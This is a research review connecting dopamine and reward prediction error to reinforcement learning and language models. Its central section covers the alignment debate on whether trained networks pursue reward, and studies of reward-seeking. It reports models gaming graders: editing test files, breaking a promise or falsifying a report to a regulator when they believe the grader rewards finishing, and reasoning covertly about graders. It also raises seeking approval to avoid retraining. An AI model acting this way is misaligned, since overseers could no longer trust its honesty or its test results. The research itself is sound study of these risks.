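If a model uses reward in its context, its internal activity might include something like a prediction error. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for one in Llama 3 70B, a model trained to predict text. The model played a small game with two choices in each round. The first choice always earned 0 and led to one of two states, where the second choice earned a reward. After seven rounds of random play, the model often worked out the best pair of choices. The 8-billion-parameter version stayed at about chance.

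The researchers compared the model's choices with those of several simple learners. The best match was Q-learning, which uses prediction errors to update its values and takes later rewards into account. A learner that repeated whatever it had done most often in each state fitted worse than chance, so copying earlier rounds does not explain the model's choices.

The researchers looked for the error signal with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features. One feature, a little under halfway through the model's 80 layers, had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learner's prediction error. It changed sharply when a reward or a move was unexpected. When they set this feature to zero, the model received less reward and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Disabling a feature unrelated to prediction error did not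 make its choices less like Q-learning.

In a second task, the model had to predict the moves of a Q-learning agent in a 5 by 5 grid. When the researchers replaced the agent's rewards with random ones, the model predicted the same moves less accurately, so here it was using the rewards as well as the earlier moves. Switching off four features that tracked prediction error also made its predictions worse.

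A third task, which had no rewards, complicates the comparison with dopamine. The model read a long sequence of names produced by a random walk around a network of linked places, and had to predict the next name. It again had a feature resembling a prediction error, this time for upcoming places. Disabling the feature reduced the model's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. Signals of this kind seem to help the model predict sequences in general, including any rewards they contain.

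A model may contain such a signal without using it. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, studied how language models learn a verb's preference for one sentence structure over another. They found error signals that could have driven this learning, but the signals had no causal role in the sentences the model then produced. Demircan and colleagues' interventions are therefore more important evidence than their correlations.

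Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) explicitly compare language models with the brain in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They trained small networks on a language model's internal activity while it solved problems, and found that fewer than 1 per cent of its "neurons" (single numbers in that activity) were enough to predict whether it would reach the right answer. They call these "value neurons". Other neurons, which they call "dopamine neurons", tracked how the chance of success changed from one paragraph to the next. One of these peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a mistake.

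Setting the top 1 per cent of value neurons in a single layer to zero reduced a model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2 to 20.3 per cent, averaged over four layers, but hardly changed its recall of facts. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left accuracy on the mathematics problems at 74.6 per cent. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that are unusually active for other reasons.

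The model receives no reward in these experiments, so the signal concerns the success it can expect, not a score it has received. In this respect, the signal resembles the dopamine that rises while a rat is still on its way to food more closely than a reward in the prompt does. But a model that gets its sums wrong may have lost the ability to do them rather than the motivation. A better test would raise the signal partway through a hard problem and measure whether the model takes longer to give up.

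## Do networks pursue the reward signal itself?

A language model may use the scores in its prompt as information without pursuing a high score. AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether training with reward produces networks that pursue reward itself. They care because a capable network of that kind might try to take control of whatever produces its reward instead of doing the work the reward was meant to encourage.

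Some of the confusion arises because people use "RL agent" in two senses. A commenter on Evan Hubinger's *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019) proposed using "RL-trained agent" for any agent produced by reinforcement learning and "reward-maximiser" for an agent that chooses its actions to get as much reward as possible. The one-weight unit that learned to press a lever is RL-trained, but it has no way to represent reward or a desire for more of it. The dispute is about how often RL-trained agents are reward-maximisers.

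### The view that reward only shapes the network

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner made the best-known case against expecting reward-maximisers, focusing on policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. He counts an agent as optimising reward if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He does not expect training to make reward an agent's main aim.

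His reason is that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these may have nothing to do with reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot finds out that the button controls its training. It has never been rewarded for anything to do with the button, so it has no reason to press it. It may even have a reason not to, since pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of picking up rubbish.

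Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce networks that want reward, since evolution selected for spreading genes and most people do not live to spread theirs. Training also selects as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies reward as for wanting reward itself. If agents get reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then agents that want reward, the goal or red things will all score equally well.

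He also rejects the argument that, because some learning algorithms provably arrive at the policy with the most reward, they would learn any available equivalent of taking drugs. The proofs assume that the agent tries every action in every situation, and a real robot that did so would soon wreck itself.

Turner thinks that some people do care about reward for its own sake, and that intelligent RL-trained agents will probably care about it a little. He also accepts that training on varied tasks might favour reward-focused thinking, because such thinking could help with both solving mazes and writing sonnets, whereas skill at mazes helps only with mazes.

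In 2022 he argued that a network early in training was no more likely to think about reward than about the colour of the walls. He made his most important concession in 2025, when he said he had not understood what pretraining would do. A language model has already read a great deal about rewards and graders when reinforcement learning begins, so training may well strengthen thoughts about them. He now says experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

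Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) makes much the same argument. People often compare reinforcement learning to training a dog to sit by giving it biscuits, but Ringer thinks it is more like asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from the ones that do and killing the others. Repeating this eventually produces a dog that sits on command without any dog having been given a biscuit.

This comparison explains a well-known failure in the video game CoinRun. Researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. The reward had selected equally for "go to the coin" and "go right", so it should not have been surprising for the agent to learn either one.

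Ringer goes further than Turner and concludes that whatever goal a model learns, it obviously won't be to get more reward, because the model never receives any. This does not follow, since a student can work for a mark that the examiners won't announce until months after the exam. The student only has to know that there will be a mark and have some idea of how to earn it.

Ringer accepts that policies given a target return do "get" reward, but classes them as generative models that reproduce patterns in their data rather than as systems that want reward. The experiments on Decision Transformer fit that description.

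### Gwern's switching levers

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objects that a policy-gradient method can produce a reward-maximiser. Gwern agrees that some networks trained this way don't pursue reward. For example, a simple network without inputs, trained by REINFORCE on two levers of which only the left gives reward, learns to choose left. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left, and even with further training it takes a long time to unlearn this.

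If a recurrent network is trained by the same method on two levers that occasionally swap rewards, and it receives its past rewards as input, it can adapt while its weights are frozen. After a swap, it chooses the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then abruptly switches to the other.

Bayes' rule could explain a number like five. Suppose the levers give a reward 75 and 25 per cent of the time, as in the earlier two-arm task. Each miss then triples the odds that the levers have just swapped. If those odds start at 1 to 100, they reach 81 to 100 after four misses, so the network should stay with its current lever. A fifth miss raises them to 243 to 100, so the network should switch.

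Gwern concludes that training has created a second algorithm inside the network, which uses a model of the levers to maximise reward, even though REINFORCE contains no such model. If the network also had an input showing which lever was currently good, it would learn to switch levers without first missing a reward.

This is only an illustration, since Gwern did not train the networks. It is believable, though, because the recurrent agents that Wang and colleagues trained do adapt in this way. It is a counterexample to the claim that policy-gradient training can produce only fixed habits.

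But it doesn't show that the recurrent network wants reward in the sense Turner meant. Gwern points out that a far simpler rule could replace the network once the problem is solved, such as "change levers if recent rewards add up to too little". That rule would make much the same choices, and few people would say that it wants anything. The relabelling argument also applies, since a network trained with the sign of its reward input reversed would behave identically. Turner's test can't be run on a bandit, because getting reward is the whole task. To distinguish pursuing reward from doing the task, an experimenter has to make the signal the agent receives differ from the reward it was trained to earn.

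### Hubinger's proposal

Hubinger had already suggested how to do this in 2019, while working at OpenAI. He proposed using reinforcement learning to train an agent that observes its last reward and has a memory, so that it can add up its rewards. At test time, the experimenter would alter the reward the agent observes and measure whether it keeps earning the original reward or starts maximising the altered signal. Hubinger wanted to compare this agent with one that never observes reward and one that is shown in advance the reward each possible action would bring. He also suggested adding noise to the signal or replacing it with a scrambled function of the reward.

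Another researcher had independently wondered what would happen if an agent could observe its reward. The researcher imagined people with a small light in the corner of their vision that came on whenever they did something that would increase their number of descendants. These people might have evolved to care about the light itself, and later found out that it was only the output of a calculation.

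Hubinger wanted to know where a trained agent's goal is stored. Training might write the goal into the weights, which he calls internalisation. Or the agent might build a model of its surroundings and training might point it at something in that model, such as the reward signal. He calls this modelling. The possible results also have less interesting explanations:

| With the signal altered, the agent | Hubinger's reading | Another possible explanation |
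|---|---|---|
| keeps earning the original reward | The goal is in the weights | The signal was never useful in training |
| maximises the new signal and loses the original reward | The goal is whatever the signal measures | The agent trusts the signal as evidence |
| does badly by both | The goal is in the weights | Unfamiliar inputs have confused it |

The middle row is the result Hubinger hoped to produce, and the hardest to interpret. Gwern's recurrent network would fall in this row. Similarly, a trained bandit agent should settle on the worse arm if its reward input is reversed, because in training that input was its only evidence of which arm was better. Such behavior doesn't show that the network pursues the signal itself, since it could be using the signal only as evidence.

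De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, defends a similar idea about people and animals. On his view, the mind uses a reward signal to estimate value, much as it uses light on the retina to estimate distance, and the value it estimates is distinct from the signal. An artificially produced reward is then like an optical illusion, which people can disregard once they know its source. If he is right, Hubinger's test needs one more condition, in which the agent can tell that the signal is false. If the agent still followed the signal, that would be much stronger evidence that it wants the signal itself.

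### The nearest experiments

Nobody seems to have published Hubinger's full comparison, but several experiments cover parts of it. In a 2018 simulation, Wang and colleagues altered the prediction error fed to a trained network, and the network's choices followed the false signal.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) studies the same weakness as a security problem. The agent is a transformer that has learned to infer the best action from a record of earlier actions and rewards. At test time, an attacker falsifies some of the rewards in the record, but the researchers score the agent on the true ones. Suppose the agent chooses between two levers with average rewards of 0.8 and 0.6. If the attacker subtracts 0.6 from the better lever's reward on 40 per cent of its pulls, that lever's recorded average falls to 0.56,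 and an agent that relies on the record will choose the wrong lever.

The researchers then trained the agent against a population of attackers, each learning to do the most damage. Under attack, the resulting agent earned more true reward than standard bandit methods, including methods designed to withstand false rewards. It had learned how far to trust the signal, which is how an agent should treat evidence. An agent that simply wanted high observed rewards would have no use for such caution. Strictly, though, this isn't the agent Hubinger described, because it learned from examples of the best action rather than by trying to earn reward.

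An agent can also receive an accurate reward signal and ignore it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at first. It gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it observes its past rewards. In training, the agent sometimes had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner.

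For the test, the researchers replaced this partner with an "anti-expert", which always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and collected repeated penalties. It did far worse than an agent acting at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1. It observed its negative rewards but did not act on them. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the original study of this agent, reports that it even repeats a wrong route after the partner has left.

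The agent could still find its way around obstacles when it made this mistake, whereas turning its view upside down left it stuck in one place. It probably made the mistake because every partner it met in training was right, so it could follow the partner without checking the rewards. Training with a wider range of partners, which Shah and colleagues mention as a possible remedy, would give the agent a reason to attend to the reward.

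The agent without a reward input is the easiest part of Hubinger's comparison to find. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that removing the most recent reward from an agent's observations made it noticeably worse at a simulated running task with infrequent rewards. In another task, performance fell slightly when the agent used data collected in advance and much more when it had to gather its own. These drops establish only that the reward signal was informative. Even a long run of zero rewards can help the agent identify which task it is in.

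Kirsch and colleagues also came close to testing whether networks pursue the reward signal itself. They trained recurrent agents in a grid where hearts gave reward and traps took it away, then swapped their effects at test time. The swap changed both the real and the observed reward, so an agent would have had to behave the same way whichever one it pursued.

These experiments suggest that a reward input steers an agent if, during training, it supplied information the agent could not get elsewhere. The bandit agents had no other source of information, while the sphere-visiting agent could also get information from its partner. None of the experiments made an agent choose between a high signal and what the signal was supposed to measure.

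### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A language model in training has no input labelled "reward". But it may have learned from its pretraining text that an automated grader will score its answer, and from earlier training what graders tend to reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such beliefs guide what models do. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

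Models sometimes say openly that they are pursuing reward. When asked for a random odd number, one version of OpenAI's o3 noticed a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and answered 4. The researchers chose this example for its clarity. They don't consider such remarks a reliable measure of reward-seeking, because a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30 and 32 per cent of their transcripts, so the frequency of these remarks barely distinguished the two versions.

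*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same group, says that describing the grader in the prompt also cannot reliably measure reward-seeking, because models may suspect a trap. One model chose the users' preference over the described grader's, reasoning that the test's actual graders would reward that choice.

They therefore trained the beliefs into the model. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, style guides and transcripts of company meetings, all written as if an invented fact were true, and trained the model to predict this text. The documents described what graders and other people prefer, but never how an AI had behaved, so the model could not copy an example.

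Early attempts, which taught the model about one party at a time, failed. The group had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned from the documents that European law required a certain coding style, it inferred that the leadership wanted that style too. A model that adopts its grader's taste might likewise be trying to please the user, using the grader's taste as a clue to the user's.

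So the final method sets the grader against someone else. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a feature f and the developer prefers its opposite. Another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of f (grader wants f, developer wants the opposite) − rate of f (grader wants the opposite, developer wants f)

Suppose f is the use of double quotation marks in code. If one copy uses them 90 per cent of the time when the grader is said to like them, and the other uses them 60 per cent of the time when the developer is said to like them, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be 0 for a model that ignored both preferences and negative for one that followed the developer's more often.

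This design avoids much of the difficulty with Hubinger's test. The model can't be treating the grader's taste as evidence of what the developer wants, because it has learned that the developer wants the opposite. It might still take the grader's taste as a sign of what good code looks like, but the researchers chose features with no right answer, such as the type of quotation mark.

### The gap grew during o3's training

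Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning for capability, with no safety training. They compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law with one another, which made six pairs. To cover each pair with three coding features and both directions of belief, they separately trained 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

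When a model already shows a feature nearly always, say 95 per cent of the time, the rate has little room to rise, so a difference in rates can hide an effect. For the comparison across training, the researchers therefore converted each rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting.

On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was compared with. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had become more obedient to anyone described as an authority, those gaps might have grown too. The researchers also considered whether later checkpoints learned the documents better, or reasoned for longer and so had more chances to recall them, and found that neither explained the result.

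The trend was strong on short programming problems and on a task that involves breaking a promise, but weaker and sometimes uncertain on two others, including a set of realistic programming exercises. The results come from a single training run.

### Honest if the grader is watching for it

The same method can test something more important than quotation marks. In the promise task, a model has to assure a supervisor that it will never use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it cannot finish its work without the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. These are the shares of runs in which the model broke its promise:

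| What the model had learned | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap would be about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The late checkpoint sometimes wrote out its reasons. In one transcript, it wrote that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure and that the grader would run tests that an honest refusal would fail. It then made the promise and broke it.

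Documents describing a grader that rewards honesty nearly stopped the late checkpoint from lying. It broke its promise about as often before the other set of documents as after, so that set did not teach it to lie. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either set than before, probably because both sets discuss honesty so much. The gap between the two copies of a checkpoint is therefore more informative than either copy's figure alone.

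The result also held in another task, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to a regulator. Again the early checkpoint's behaviour depended only slightly on what it had learned about the grader, while the late checkpoint's depended on it heavily. A model like this could pass an honesty test because it believes honesty is being graded, in which case passing would be little evidence of how it behaves when it believes otherwise.

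### Checking the measure

To check that the method measures what it should, the group trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party every time. It did less well for the user-pleasing model on the other three sets of tasks, where that model leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the model, which had learned its role least well, rather than to the method. They may be right, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training did move it towards the user, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results.

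A better check used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained independently. Both had learned to reward-hack, which here meant passing programming tests by editing the test files. A model can reward-hack without seeking reward, since it could learn to skip difficult tests out of habit, without representing a grader at all. But a model that hacks in many ways probably has some general idea of what gets rewarded, so its grader gap should be larger.

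On the choice between two ways of building a list in Python, the average gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that hacked. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to hack more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gap can't come from the models recognising their usual hack.

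These models still don't provide a known right answer, because nobody had established by other means how much each one sought reward. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the beliefs had reliable effects, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the training didn't work.

### Reward-seeking without a reward input

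These results count against Ringer's claim that a model cannot pursue reward because it never receives any. The late o3 checkpoint had no reward input, yet its behaviour depended heavily on what it had learned about graders and believed would be rewarded. The sphere-visiting agent had a reward input but disregarded it. Whether a network has a reward input is therefore a poor guide to whether it seeks reward.

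They are easier to reconcile with Turner's account of how training works. If reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and a pretrained model sometimes reasons about its grader, then training will strengthen that reasoning whenever it helps the model earn reward. Guessing what the grader will reward is useful in almost every training task, and Turner had allowed for something similar in an agent trained on both mazes and sonnets. His prediction that reward would not become a main motive looks less likely to hold for language models than it did in 2022, as he partly conceded in a later note.

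The researchers changed the weights to change the beliefs, so the experiment is not a frozen-weight test. Højmark and colleagues also cite a result from Anthropic, which found that its model Claude Fable 5 internally represents how easily a training environment can be exploited, and that it increasingly reasons about graders without saying so. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This comes closer to a frozen-weight test, because an intervention on a model's activity can take effect without any relearning.

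A belief about the grader has little in common with dopamine's motivating effect. Teaching a model that the grader likes honesty changes which action it expects to be rewarded, much like teaching a rat that a different lever now delivers the sugar. Robinson and Berridge instead made their rats short of salt, which made the rats want it more without changing which lever they expected to deliver it. A comparable experiment on a language model would change how much the model values the grader's approval without changing its beliefs about the grader.

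### An end or a means

Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers two kinds of motive. A model might value the grader's approval as an end in itself, which they call terminal reward-seeking. Or it might want approval as a means to something else, which they call instrumental. For example, it might seek approval because a model that scores badly is likely to be retrained and lose its present goals. Both motives lead to the same behaviour as long as a grader is present and has power over the model, so both produce a large gap.

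Turner's claim was about valuing reward for its own sake, so the experiment does not settle it. The promise task doesn't apply his test either, because the model earned its reward by finishing the task and had to choose between finishing and keeping its word. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward in the current episode, and argues that several similar motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

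The two motives should lead to different behavior when a grader still scores the model but can no longer affect it. A model that seeks approval for its own sake should keep pleasing the grader, while one that seeks it only to avoid retraining has no reason to. The same kind of invented documents could in principle teach a model that its scores no longer have consequences. Getting the model to believe them would be difficult, since a model with something to protect has good reason to suspect a trick.

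## Agents whose wants can be changed without retraining

Robinson and Berridge changed what a salt lever was worth to their rats without teaching them anything new about it. Few of the networks described so far allow a similar change. A reward of 1 is worth the same to an RL² agent in every task, and a Decision Transformer's target return determines which past episodes it imitates without making reward worth more to it. A few designs keep what the agent has learned separate from what it currently values, so its values can change while its knowledge stays the same.

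### A separate value for each kind of reward

Ordinary value learning stores one number per situation. If a lever brings disgusting salt, its value might fall to −1, but the reason for the low value isn't stored. When the animal later runs short of salt, the lever's value therefore can't become positive until the animal tastes salt again.

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward, such as food, water or salt. Each kind i has its own prediction error,

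δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next state) − Vᵢ(current state)

where rᵢ is the amount of that reward received. The brain combines the values only when it needs to act:

V = Σ mᵢVᵢ

The need weight mᵢ is how much the animal currently wants reward i. It can be negative, and it changes with the state of the body.

Suppose one lever predicts sugar, another predicts salt and a third predicts nothing, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first delivery of salt raises the salt lever's salt value from 0 to 0.1, the second raises it to 0.19, and after 50 it is almost 1. The need weight for sugar is 1 throughout, so the levers are worth:

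| Lever | Learned sugar value | Learned salt value | Worth if salt weight is −1 | If it is 0.5 | If it is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Salt | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Millidge and colleagues keep the learned values the same throughout but set the salt weight to −1 for normal rats and 0.5 for salt-starved ones. Given a choice between the salt lever and a lever that predicts nothing, a rat should choose the second at −1 and the salt lever at 0.5. If the need were severe enough to raise the weight to 1.5, the rat should prefer salt even to sugar.

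Zhang and colleagues' model of incentive salience needed a logarithm to get this result. Reward bases need only multiplication, because they store an expected amount of salt, which is neither good nor bad in itself.

### How the model compares with animals

Millidge and colleagues trained a simulated rat on the salt and sugar levers for 100 trials, then changed only its salt weight. It immediately approached the salt lever, as the real rats did, whereas an ordinary value learner kept avoiding it. They chose 0.5 because it matched the rats' behaviour, so the size of the effect is not a prediction. They also have to assume that rats keep track of salt from the start, before they ever need it.

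The group then modelled the experiment by Papageorgiou and colleagues, in which rats ate their fill of one of two rewards. The dopamine response to the lever for that reward was already lower on the first trial afterwards. The model reproduces this drop if it multiplies each prediction error by its need weight, although the researchers fitted two weights to only eight measurements.

Multiplying the errors also makes learning depend on need. Each value now changes by α × mᵢ² × δᵢ, so an animal with no need for food learns nothing about where food is. This agrees with a study in which animals trained while full later responded to food as if they had never learned the cue for it. The salt result still holds only because the salt weight in training was −1, whose square is 1. A rat indifferent to salt during training would have learned nothing about the lever.

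If the brain keeps separate values, some dopamine cells should respond more to one kind of reward than another. Millidge and colleagues found only one published experiment that could test this, with recordings from 19 dopamine cells in one monkey. The monkey saw pictures that indicated whether juice or banana was coming, and how much. Seven of the cells responded to the type of reward as well as its value, and across cells, the response to the most juice was almost uncorrelated with the response to the most banana. Two cells fired clearly less after the picture for the larger piece of banana, the monkey's second-favourite reward.

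Most cells responded to a mixture of the two, so the simplest version of the model, with one group of cells per reward, looks wrong. Millidge and colleagues showed in a simulation that separate values can still be learned from mixed signals. But the monkey wanted both foods throughout, so these recordings support only the claim that the values are learned separately. The evidence that need reweights them comes from the rats.

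### Dopamine at the moment of choice

The need weights still have to reach the cells that store the values. Millidge and colleagues suggest that background dopamine carries these weights, while bursts and dips in dopamine carry the prediction errors. Dopamine would then be a motivational channel in the full sense, but this part of the model is speculative.

A better-tested account of what dopamine does during a choice is the opponent-actor model of Collins and Frank (2014), in *Opponent Actor Learning (OpAL)*. It relies on two populations of cells in the striatum. Dopamine excites cells with D1 receptors, which promote actions, and inhibits cells with D2 receptors, which hold actions back. In the model, the D1 cells learn each action's benefits, G, and the D2 cells learn its costs, N. After each outcome,

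G changes by α × G × δ, and N changes by −α × N × δ

Each change is proportional to the current G or N, so G grows faster and faster for frequently rewarded actions, while N grows for disappointing ones. As a result, G becomes better at distinguishing between good options, and N between bad ones.

The strength of an action at the moment of choice is

Act = β(1 + ρ)G − β(1 − ρ)N

where β sets how consistently the animal picks the stronger action and ρ, between −1 and 1, stands for the dopamine level. The probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power of its Act.

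Suppose a rat can climb a barrier for a large meal or take a small one nearby. Climbing has G = 2 and N = 1.5, the easy option has G = 1 and N = 0.6, and β is 1:

| Dopamine level ρ | Act, climbing | Act, easy option | Probability of climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.20 | 0.74 |

Dopamine changes how quickly the rat acts as well as what it does. The model adds a delay of 1/(1 + e^(Act − θ)) to a basic reaction time, where θ is a threshold. With θ at 0 and G and N fixed, the delay before climbing falls from 0.78 at the lowest dopamine level in the table to 0.10 at the highest.

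### Would the rat change its mind on the first trial?

Collins and Frank tested the model on a barrier experiment. When four pellets lay behind the barrier and two in the open arm, normal rats climbed the barrier but rats with depleted dopamine mostly did not. The depleted rats still climbed when the open arm was empty, so they were able to. The model reproduced both results after Collins and Frank lowered ρ from 0 to −0.55 with learning switched off.

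Niv and colleagues had predicted that a rat's choice would not change on its first trial after the depletion, whereas OpAL implies that it should change immediately. The barrier results alone can't show which prediction is right, but Collins and Frank cite other experiments that favour an immediate effect. In one, patients with Parkinson's disease who took dopamine medication only after learning became better at choosing the most rewarding options. In another, researchers used light to activate D1 or D2 cells on one side of rodents' brains during a choice. Activating D1 cells made the animals favour the opposite side, and activating D2 cells made them avoid it. Recent rewards affected how far the light shifted their choices, so the light was not just forcing a movement.

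*Adaptive Cost-Benefit Control Fueled by Striatal Dopamine* (Frank, 2025) reviews later evidence that extends this to effort in people. When the benefits of a mentally demanding task outweighed its costs, people with more dopamine in part of the striatum were more responsive to the difference. The stimulant methylphenidate had the same effect on people who started with low dopamine levels. Frank acknowledges that the role of D2 cells in avoiding costs is controversial and that some findings in the accumbens do not fit his account. This matters here because he applies the account mainly to the dorsal striatum, while the barrier experiment depleted dopamine in the accumbens.

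### A dopamine level the agent sets for itself

In the original model, the researchers choose ρ. Jaskir and Frank (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, let the agent set it from its own history. Their version, OpAL*, estimates how often its choices of any kind have been rewarded, and once it is confident that the rate is above or below one half, it sets

ρ = k × (estimated reward rate − 0.5)

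If the estimate is 0.7 and k is 2, then ρ is 0.4 and benefits count for more. Where rewards are scarce, ρ is negative and costs count for more, which helps the agent rule out the worst options. Across a wide range of settings, OpAL* learned to pick the best option faster than standard Q-learning and UCB, which favours rarely tried options. Its advantage was largest when rewards were rare and there were many options.

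*Learning the payoffs and costs of actions* showed that G and N in the original model can both shrink to zero when an agent repeats an action that brings first a penalty and then a reward. Jaskir and Frank's new version keeps them stable by scaling prediction errors and slowing learning as the agent grows more certain of its surroundings.

OpAL* therefore sets its own dopamine level according to how rewarding the environment has been. It has no hunger, and it stores a single benefit for each action, so it could not start seeking salt without also seeking everything else more. Reward bases have the opposite limitation. They can switch an animal from sugar to salt, but in the published simulations no lever takes more effort than another.

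### Policies that take reward weights as input

A self-driving car should stay in its lane and avoid obstacles, but these aims can conflict, and different users may want a different balance between them. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the environment returns a separate reward for each aim, and the user supplies a list of weights, usually positive numbers that add up to 1. A preference-conditioned policy receives these weights as an input along with its observation.

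De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, describe how to train one with a version of PPO. Each training episode uses a new random w. The critic also receives w and predicts a separate return for each aim, which gives a separate advantage for each. The training rule then multiplies each advantage by its weight and adds them up, so the policy gradient is proportional to

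(w₁ × advantage₁ + w₂ × advantage₂ + …) × gradient of ln π(action | observation, w)

Suppose overtaking has an advantage of 0.5 for speed and −0.3 for comfort. If the user's weights w are 0.8 for speed and 0.2 for comfort, the total is 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34, and training makes overtaking more likely. If the weights are swapped, the total is 0.10 − 0.24 = −0.14, and training makes it less likely. Both updates go into the same network, which has to learn to overtake for one user and hold back for the other. After training, a user can change w mid-journey and the driving should change at once.

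Training with this input favours the behaviour with the highest average return under the given weights, so the policy does not learn to imitate lucky gambles, as a policy given a target return can.

The policy may still ignore the weights, and de las Heras Molins and colleagues show that the usual measures of success can miss this. One common measure, expected utility, pools everything the agent achieved under any weights, then scores each user by the best result in the pool. An agent could drive as comfortably as possible when asked for speed and as fast as possible when asked for comfort, and still get a perfect score because the pool contains both kinds of driving. The researchers propose instead using a rank correlation to check whether the return for each aim rises with its weight. An agent that follows the weights perfectly would score 1, one that ignores them would score about 0, and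 the driving agent above would score −1.

That check is close to a frozen-weight test. It would also be a sensible test for any supposed motivational channel, because it shows whether behaviour changes and whether the change is in the right direction.

How the weights enter the network may matter. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) processes the weights and the observation separately, then combines the two sets of features element by element, so the weights alter how the policy represents the road. Other groups have applied the approach to humanoid robots. *PCHC* (2026) lets the user trade off several aims but keeps a separate reward for the basic task, which the user's weights cannot switch off. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) also trains a single policy for all preferences.

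### Supplying a whole reward function

A list of weights covers only the aims that someone chose before training. Reward bases share this limit, and they are also limited because the values they learn depend on how the agent behaved during learning. Suppose a rat explores a maze while it wants only sugar, so at the last junction it always turns left, towards the sugar, and never right, towards the salt. The maze's entrance then has a salt value of 0, and multiplying that by a larger salt weight doesn't make the entrance more attractive.

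Millidge and colleagues tested their reward-bases agent in a 36-square room, where it had to switch between three objects as the objects' worth changed. It adapted much faster than an ordinary value learner but still needed some retraining after each switch. The researchers attributed this to limited experience, though values learned under old habits would also have this effect.

The comparison method in that room was the successor representation, which stores how often the agent can expect to visit each place from each other place, with later visits discounted. Multiplying these expected visits by any list of rewards gives the values. The successor representation performed about as well as reward bases but stored 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers instead of 36 × 3 = 108. Successor features need less storage because they track a few chosen features of each place instead of the places themselves, which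 makes them much like reward bases.

Forward-backward representations learn a compressed version of the expected visits for a whole family of policies, so the agent can switch from its old policy when rewards change. Suppose an agent is at a junction, with a discount of 0.9 per step. Going left reaches sugar in one step, and going right reaches salt in two, so the discounted visits are 0.9 for the sugar and 0.81 for the salt. If sugar is worth 1 and salt −1, left is worth 0.9 and right −0.81. If salt becomes worth 2, right is worth 1.62 and the agent should go right instead.

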